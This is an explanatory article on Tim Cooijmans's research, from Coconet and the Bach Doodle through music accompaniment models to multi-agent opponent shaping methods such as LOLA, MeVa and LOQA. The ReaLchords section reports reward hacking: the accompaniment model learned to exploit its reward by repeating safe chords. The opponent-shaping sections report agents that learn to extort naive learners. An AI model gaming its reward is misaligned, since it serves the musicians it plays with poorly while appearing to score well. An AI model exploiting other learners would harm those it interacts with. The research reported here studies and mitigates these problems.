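On 21 March 2019, Google marked Bach's 334th birthday with its first AI-powered Doodle, an interactive version of the logo on its home page. Users wrote a two-measure melody, and Coconet, trained on 306 of Bach's chorale harmonizations, added the other three voices.

The original network took more than 40 seconds per harmonization in a web browser. In *The Bach Doodle*, Huang, Hawthorne and colleagues (2019) described how they cut this to 2 seconds. Most of the gain came from a less computationally intensive convolution, which filters each channel separately before mixing them. This change brought the time down to 7 seconds. Spacing the filters out let the network cover the same area with fewer layers. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 reduced the download to about 400 KB. Slower devices sent their melodies to Google's servers, which handled just over half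 of the harmonizations.

Coconet received more than 55 million requests in three days. Users contributed 21.6 million of the results to a public dataset and rated 53.8% of the compositions "Good". Ratings were optional, and the Bach Doodle included no other model for comparison, so the figure is weak evidence of Coconet's quality in absolute terms.

Experienced users complained about parallel fifths and octaves, in which two voices move together while staying a fifth or an octave apart. Bach was careful to avoid them. Huang, Hawthorne and colleagues counted 0.365 parallel fifths per measure in the Doodle's output, against 0.023 in the chorales, and 0.391 parallel octaves against 0.009. They noted that Bach's own parallels often fall at the ends of phrases, where they are acceptable, and that the training data did not mark phrase endings. This may explain why the model put parallels in the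 wrong places, but not why it produced so many more of them than Bach did. Parallels were more common when the input melody went beyond the range or the largest leap in the training data, which accounts for some of the excess.

### Credit for Coconet

Accounts of who created the model differ in emphasis. On his CV, Cooijmans lists it under his 2016 internship and writes that he "conceived a generative model of Bach's chorales" that later powered the Doodle. Google's *Honoring J.S. Bach with our first AI-powered Doodle* credits Anna Huang, then an AI resident at Magenta, with developing Coconet and does not mention Cooijmans. The research paper lists Huang first and Cooijmans second and marks them as equal contributors.

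These statements can all be true, because conceiving a model is different from developing it. They leave unclear who had which idea and who did which part of the work. Cooijmans is not an author of the Doodle paper, but he is thanked in it for co-writing the Magenta blog post about Coconet.

### From scores to sound

Cooijmans's next music papers had other lead authors, mostly from Mila. *Harmonic Recomposition using Conditional Autoregressive Modeling* (Kastner, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) named Coconet as a direct inspiration. Kyle Kastner's group used 103 four-part pieces associated with the Renaissance composer Josquin des Prez. One network compressed each measure into a small grid of codes, and a second generated new codes to fit a given series of chords. The results were coherent when the second network received only the chords, but it produced dissonances and long silences when it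 also received the previous measure. The paper includes examples but no listening test.

*MIDI-DDSP* (Wu, Manilow and colleagues, 2021) models the timbre and phrasing that notation leaves out, which Cooijmans had wanted to get from raw audio in 2016. It splits a performance into three levels, from top to bottom: the notes; six settings for each note, including volume, vibrato and brightness; and the 127 numbers that control a synthesizer at each moment. Networks fill in each lower level from the one above, and a user can edit any level.

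Yusong Wu's group trained the system on about three hours of solo recordings covering 13 instruments. Listeners found its output more realistic than an earlier neural system's and two conventional synthesizers', including the commercial sampler in Ableton. It works only for instruments playing one note at a time, so the group used Coconet to write the notes of a chorale and then generated each voice separately.

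*SUNMASK* (Kastner, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2023) came closest to Coconet's method. The model starts from random symbols, then repeatedly predicts replacements and mixes them with the old symbols according to a mask. Like Coconet, it doesn't compose in a fixed order. It also uses the mask during training to weight examples by their expected difficulty.

### ReaLchords, a live accompanist

*Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to play chords under a melody as someone performs it. Coconet can revise a score repeatedly, but this model cannot change a chord after playing it. It has to choose each chord before the melody note it will accompany, using only the earlier notes and chords.

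The group first trained the model to imitate 38,000 melody and chord pairs from popular songs. This was not enough because the songs contained only good accompaniments. Once the model played a wrong chord, it was in a situation not covered by its training, and it tended to continue its own progression regardless of the melody.

Reinforcement learning addressed this by having the model accompany whole melodies and learn from its own output, mistakes included. Other networks, trained to tell real pairs of melody and chords from mismatched ones, supplied the reward. The model also had a teacher, a network trained with the entire melody as input. The aim was to maximize

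reward − β · KL(student, teacher)

where the KL divergence measures how far the student's chord probabilities are from the teacher's, and β sets how much that matters. The teacher gives low probability to a chord that will clash with the coming notes. To match it, the student has to anticipate those notes from what it has heard so far. The group used REINFORCE with a learned baseline, the algorithm that Cooijmans and Martens had connected to UORO.

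| Model | Melody time that fits the chord | Variety of chord lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.0% | 2.21 |
| With the teacher, no reward networks | 46.4% | 1.80 |
| ReaLchords | 48.2% | 1.35 |
| ReaLchords, also rewarded on short passages | 54.3% | 1.66 |
| Teacher | 63.7% | 1.90 |
| Original songs | 70.9% | 2.19 |

In a listening test with ten musicians, both versions of ReaLchords beat the model trained by imitation alone and the version that used only the teacher. The difference was clearest in a test where the melody shifted by six semitones partway through. The imitation model's harmony got worse and never recovered, while ReaLchords soon adapted to the new key. ReaLchords improved mainly on harmony. On the paper's measure of how well chord changes line up with the melody, ReaLchords did no better than imitation, and its chord lengths became less varied.

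*ReaLJam* (Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), again co-authored by Cooijmans, introduced an interface for playing with the model. It shows the planned chords falling toward a keyboard a few beats ahead, so the player can anticipate them too. Six experienced musicians gave average ratings of 4.3 out of 5 for enjoyment and 3.5 for how interesting the music was.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) addressed the loss of variety in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, a follow-up paper written with Courville and Huang but without Cooijmans. They argued that ReaLchords had learned to exploit its reward by repeating safe chords. One musician complained that it "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Wu and colleagues added a network that learns during training to tell the model's chords from real ones, and rewarded the model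 for fooling it.

Twelve musicians rated the new model significantly higher than ReaLchords for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. The new model had also trained on more data, and the version of ReaLchords in the comparison lacked the rewards for short passages, so the ratings alone do not show that the added network caused the improvement. In simulations, removing only that network made the chords less varied, which supports the claim that it helped. Both models trained on melodies that did not change in response to their chords. Wu, Brade and colleagues did not train two players to adapt to each other, which they left for future work.

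## Multi-agent learning, opponent shaping and the move to Basis, 2023-2026

At the end of his doctorate, Cooijmans studied players that adapt to each other. He explains on his CV that the problem interests him because gradient descent fails when several agents learn at once, and he thinks the way it fails can "teach us something about learning in general". He led one paper on the problem, *Meta-Value Learning*, and co-authored three more led by Milad Aghajohari and Juan Agustin Duque, who were also in Courville's group.

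### Why naive learners defect

The standard example of this failure is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these rewards (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Games with this structure are called social dilemmas.

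In the iterated version, the same two players meet repeatedly and remember the last round, so each can respond to the other's move. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates gets −1 per round, while one who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, so cooperation is in the player's own interest.

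A policy for this game consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for after each of the four possible outcomes. The obvious way to learn them is for each player to follow the gradient of its own total reward. A player that does this is called a naive learner, because the gradient treats the other player as fixed. Two random policies barely respond to each other, and against an unresponsive opponent, defecting earns one point more per round than cooperating. Both players therefore learn to defect, and then neither can do better by changing alone. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured an average reward of −1.98 per round for two naive learners, almost exactly the reward for mutual defection.

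Their own method, LOLA, has each player evaluate its policy after an imagined learning step by the opponent. Player 1 updates its parameters θ₁ as follows:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected total rewards, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each player's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. Without the last term, this is naive learning. The last term measures how player 1 can change the direction of the opponent's next step, weighted by how much that step matters to player 1. Two LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06. Learning that accounts for one's influence on other learners is called opponent shaping.

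### Meta-Value Learning

LOLA is based on a single step of lookahead and the assumption that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. It also ignores the learner's own future updates. Differentiating through more learning steps is possible, but the computation grows with each one, much as it does for BPTT over a long sequence.

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, treated the learning process itself as a game. In this "meta-game", the state is the pair of current policies, and a move is a change to one's own policy. The reward at each stage is the return f that the current policies would earn in the original game. If x stands for both players' parameters, the meta-value of x is the discounted sum of returns along the future course of learning:

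V(x) = f(x) + γf(x′) + γ²f(x″) + …

Here x′ is the pair of policies after one learning step, x″ the pair after two, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. The same definition in recursive form is:

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), where x′ = x + α∇V(x)

V and f have one value for each player, and ∇ takes the gradient of each player's value with respect to that player's own parameters. Player i then learns by the rule:

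xᵢ ← xᵢ + α∇ᵢVᵢ(x)

This is naive learning with V in place of f. Unlike f, V accounts for the opponent's reaction. Defecting against a cooperative opponent brings a high return now, but has a low meta-value if the opponent will soon learn to defect too.

If γ is 0, V equals f and the method reduces to naive learning. For a small γ, V is approximately f(x) + γf(x + α∇f(x)). The second term is the return after one naive step, as in LOLA, except that LOLA moves only the opponent. Larger values of γ give more weight to later steps. When every player uses the method, the learning steps inside V are the ones the players take, which removes the inconsistency in LOLA.

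The definition is circular, since V depends on x′, which depends on the gradient of V. Cooijmans and his co-authors therefore trained a neural network V̂ to approximate it. Their procedure, MeVa, starts from random policies and follows the gradient of V̂ for a number of learning steps, recording the return f at each one. It then adjusts V̂ to reduce the squared difference between V̂(x) and f(x) + γV̂(x′), and repeats. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains value functions in the same way, but over moves in a game instead of changes to a policy. The network only has to output a value for each player, and the learner gets its update by differentiating that value.

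An untrained network's gradients are meaningless, so for the harder games the group had the network predict only the future part of the meta-value and added the exact gradient of f. They also trained it on many discount rates at once. With a single fixed rate, the agents fell back into mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the results depend on these details as well as the central idea.

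### What the method learned

The first test was the Logistic Game, in which each player's policy is a single number. The game has two stable outcomes. Both players prefer the same one, but neither can reach it alone. Naive learners end up at whichever outcome is closer to their starting point. LOLA reached the better outcome from only slightly more starting points than naive learners did. With γ above 0.9, MeVa reached it from every starting point tested.

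The main experiments used policies of five numbers in three repeated games: the iterated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In Chicken, a player who drives straight wins a point from one who swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. MeVa's opponents were a naive learner, LOLA and M-MAML, which chooses a good starting policy and then learns naively. Each cell gives MeVa's average reward, then its opponent's.

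| Opponent | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.55, −2.00 | 0.24, −0.24 | 0.96, −0.98 |
| LOLA | −1.15, −1.03 | 0.30, −0.30 | −0.23, 0.14 |
| M-MAML | −0.53, −1.99 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.17, −0.91 |
| MeVa | −1.05 each | 0.00 each | −0.08 each |

Two MeVa learners came close to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and avoided disaster in Chicken, where two LOLA learners averaged −1.64. Against a naive learner, MeVa earned more than the −1 that mutual cooperation would have given it, while the naive learner earned no more than it would have from mutual defection. LOLA was the hardest opponent, and did slightly better than MeVa in two of the three games. (The paper's main text has MeVa slightly extorting LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, but the results table and its caption show the reverse.)

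MeVa beat the naive learner with a form of extortion that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. An extortionate policy links the two players' rewards so that the opponent gains by cooperating but the extortioner gains more. MeVa adopted such a policy almost immediately, then appeared to exploit the naive learner's slow adaptation to make the terms even more favourable to itself.

The method's main weakness is that it is hard to scale. The value network takes every parameter of both players as input, which is easy with five numbers each but very hard when the policies are neural networks. The learner also has to see its opponent's parameters during training. Cooijmans and colleagues suggested describing policies by their behaviour instead, but did not test this. They also had no proof that the method converges. Cooijmans's CV lists the paper as accepted at an ICML 2023 workshop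 and submitted to NeurIPS 2023.

### Exploitation or cooperation

An agent that can learn to steer other learners can exploit them as well as secure their cooperation. The clearest example is M-FOS, which Lu, Willi and colleagues introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), a year before MeVa. M-FOS plays the same meta-game as MeVa, but a trained network picks the next policy directly, so the policy can change abruptly instead of moving in small gradient steps.

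In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14, worse than under permanent mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and plain defection faster than its opponent could adapt. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* also reports a large win over LOLA, −0.73 against −2.09, but only for a version trained with a genetic algorithm. The version trained with standard reinforcement learning roughly tied with LOLA, and Cooijmans's group got −1.02 for each side when they reran the code.

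This kind of exploitation is common among shaping methods. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) compared three of them, including M-FOS, against a standard reinforcement learning agent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and all three produced policies resembling extortion.

One reply is that exploitation works on naive learners, who have good reason to learn differently. In the MeVa experiments, a player facing MeVa would raise its own reward from −2.00 to −1.03 by switching from naive learning to LOLA, and would lower MeVa's from −0.55 to −1.15. When both sides shape each other, extortion no longer benefits either side. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each and learned something close to tit-for-tat, though only with a training schedule that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents.

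This is a reasonable answer where every player can choose how it learns, but it doesn't help a player that cannot switch. The combined reward of MeVa and the naive learner was also lower in their unequal match (−2.55) than under mutual cooperation (−2). So shaping produces cooperation in these games mainly when the players are about equally good at it.

### Shaping with neural networks

Aghajohari and Duque worked on the problem of scale in the three papers they led. A common test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets one point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. If both players take every coin they can, they average zero points. Cooperation means leaving the other player's coins alone, which requires a sequence of moves and a neural network policy.

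*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) addresses a flaw in POLA, a refinement of LOLA that had learned to cooperate in the Coin Game. POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, and an opponent that planned its moves by tree search could exploit it. Best Response Shaping trains the agent against a "detective", a network that learns to play the best response to whichever agent it faces. The detective simulates how the agent would behave after each move the detective could make. The agent's gradient passes through these simulations, so the agent can learn which changes in its behaviour would make a best responder treat it better. The tree-search opponent cooperated fully with the resulting agents.

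The method also trains the agent against a copy of itself. Aghajohari's group proved that in symmetric games this is equivalent to sharing rewards. In *Meta-Value Learning*, Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville had warned that shared rewards might produce cooperation "for the wrong reasons", because they wanted agents to cooperate only out of self-interest. The agents' cooperation with their own copies is therefore weak evidence for the method. The tree-search result is better evidence because that opponent optimized only its own reward.

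LOQA, which appeared at ICLR in 2024, dispenses with the detective. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assumed that the opponent chooses each action b with a probability that depends on its estimated value Q(b), the total reward the opponent can expect after taking it:

p(b) = exp(Q(b)) / Σ exp(Q(b′))

The sum runs over all the opponent's possible actions b′. If the opponent expects −1 from cooperating and −2 from defecting, the formula gives a 73% probability of cooperation. If the agent retaliates more strongly, so that defecting is worth −3, that probability rises to 88%. The agent can therefore shape the opponent by changing what each action is worth to it, without simulating any learning steps.

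In the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, LOQA agents averaged 0.30 with each other, close to the 0.35 of two players who always cooperate, and lost only 0.05 against a player who always defected. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA. On larger grids, every LOQA run up to 6 × 6 met a strict standard for cooperating without being exploited, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it beyond 3 × 3. The group chose that standard knowing that LOQA scored higher, and ran each method only three times, but LOQA also reached the easier standards at least ten times faster. LOQA requires a fixed list of possible actions and cannot shape an opponent that does not choose actions according to their value.

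Duque led the third paper, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which Mila lists as an oral presentation at ICLR 2025. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Advantage Alignment makes actions that benefit both sides more likely. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), which takes up the method, gives the rule. For two players, player 1 replaces its own advantage at step t, A₁(t), with:

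A₁(t) + βγ · S(t) · A₂(t)

A₂(t) is the other player's advantage, S(t) is a discounted sum of player 1's earlier advantages, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The rule favours actions that help the other player when play has gone well for player 1 so far (S is positive), and actions that hurt the other player when it has gone badly (S is negative). This makes the agent's behaviour similar to tit-for-tat.

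Duque and his co-authors proved that LOLA and LOQA already do this implicitly. Their version is simpler and also handles continuous actions, such as how much to offer in a negotiation. They reported the best results to date on a range of social dilemmas. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) still uses a version of the Coin Game.

### Basis

Cooijmans is now a research scientist at Basis, a nonprofit that aims to work out the mathematical principles of reasoning and learning, build software based on them, and apply it to hard problems in science and society. According to his biography there, he focuses on the dynamics and stability of gradient-based learning, including in recurrent networks and multi-agent reinforcement learning. He does not discuss AI safety, risk or governance in that biography or in his CV.

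Cooijmans is the sixth of seven authors of *Wasserstein Residuals* (July 2026), a paper on using a few snapshots to reconstruct how a population changes over time when no individual is tracked between them. The method assumes that the population moves downhill on an unknown energy landscape, and fits the landscape and the path between snapshots together. On data from developing human stem cells, its average error was 0.58, compared with 1.05 for the best earlier method tested that also learned a single, unchanging landscape.
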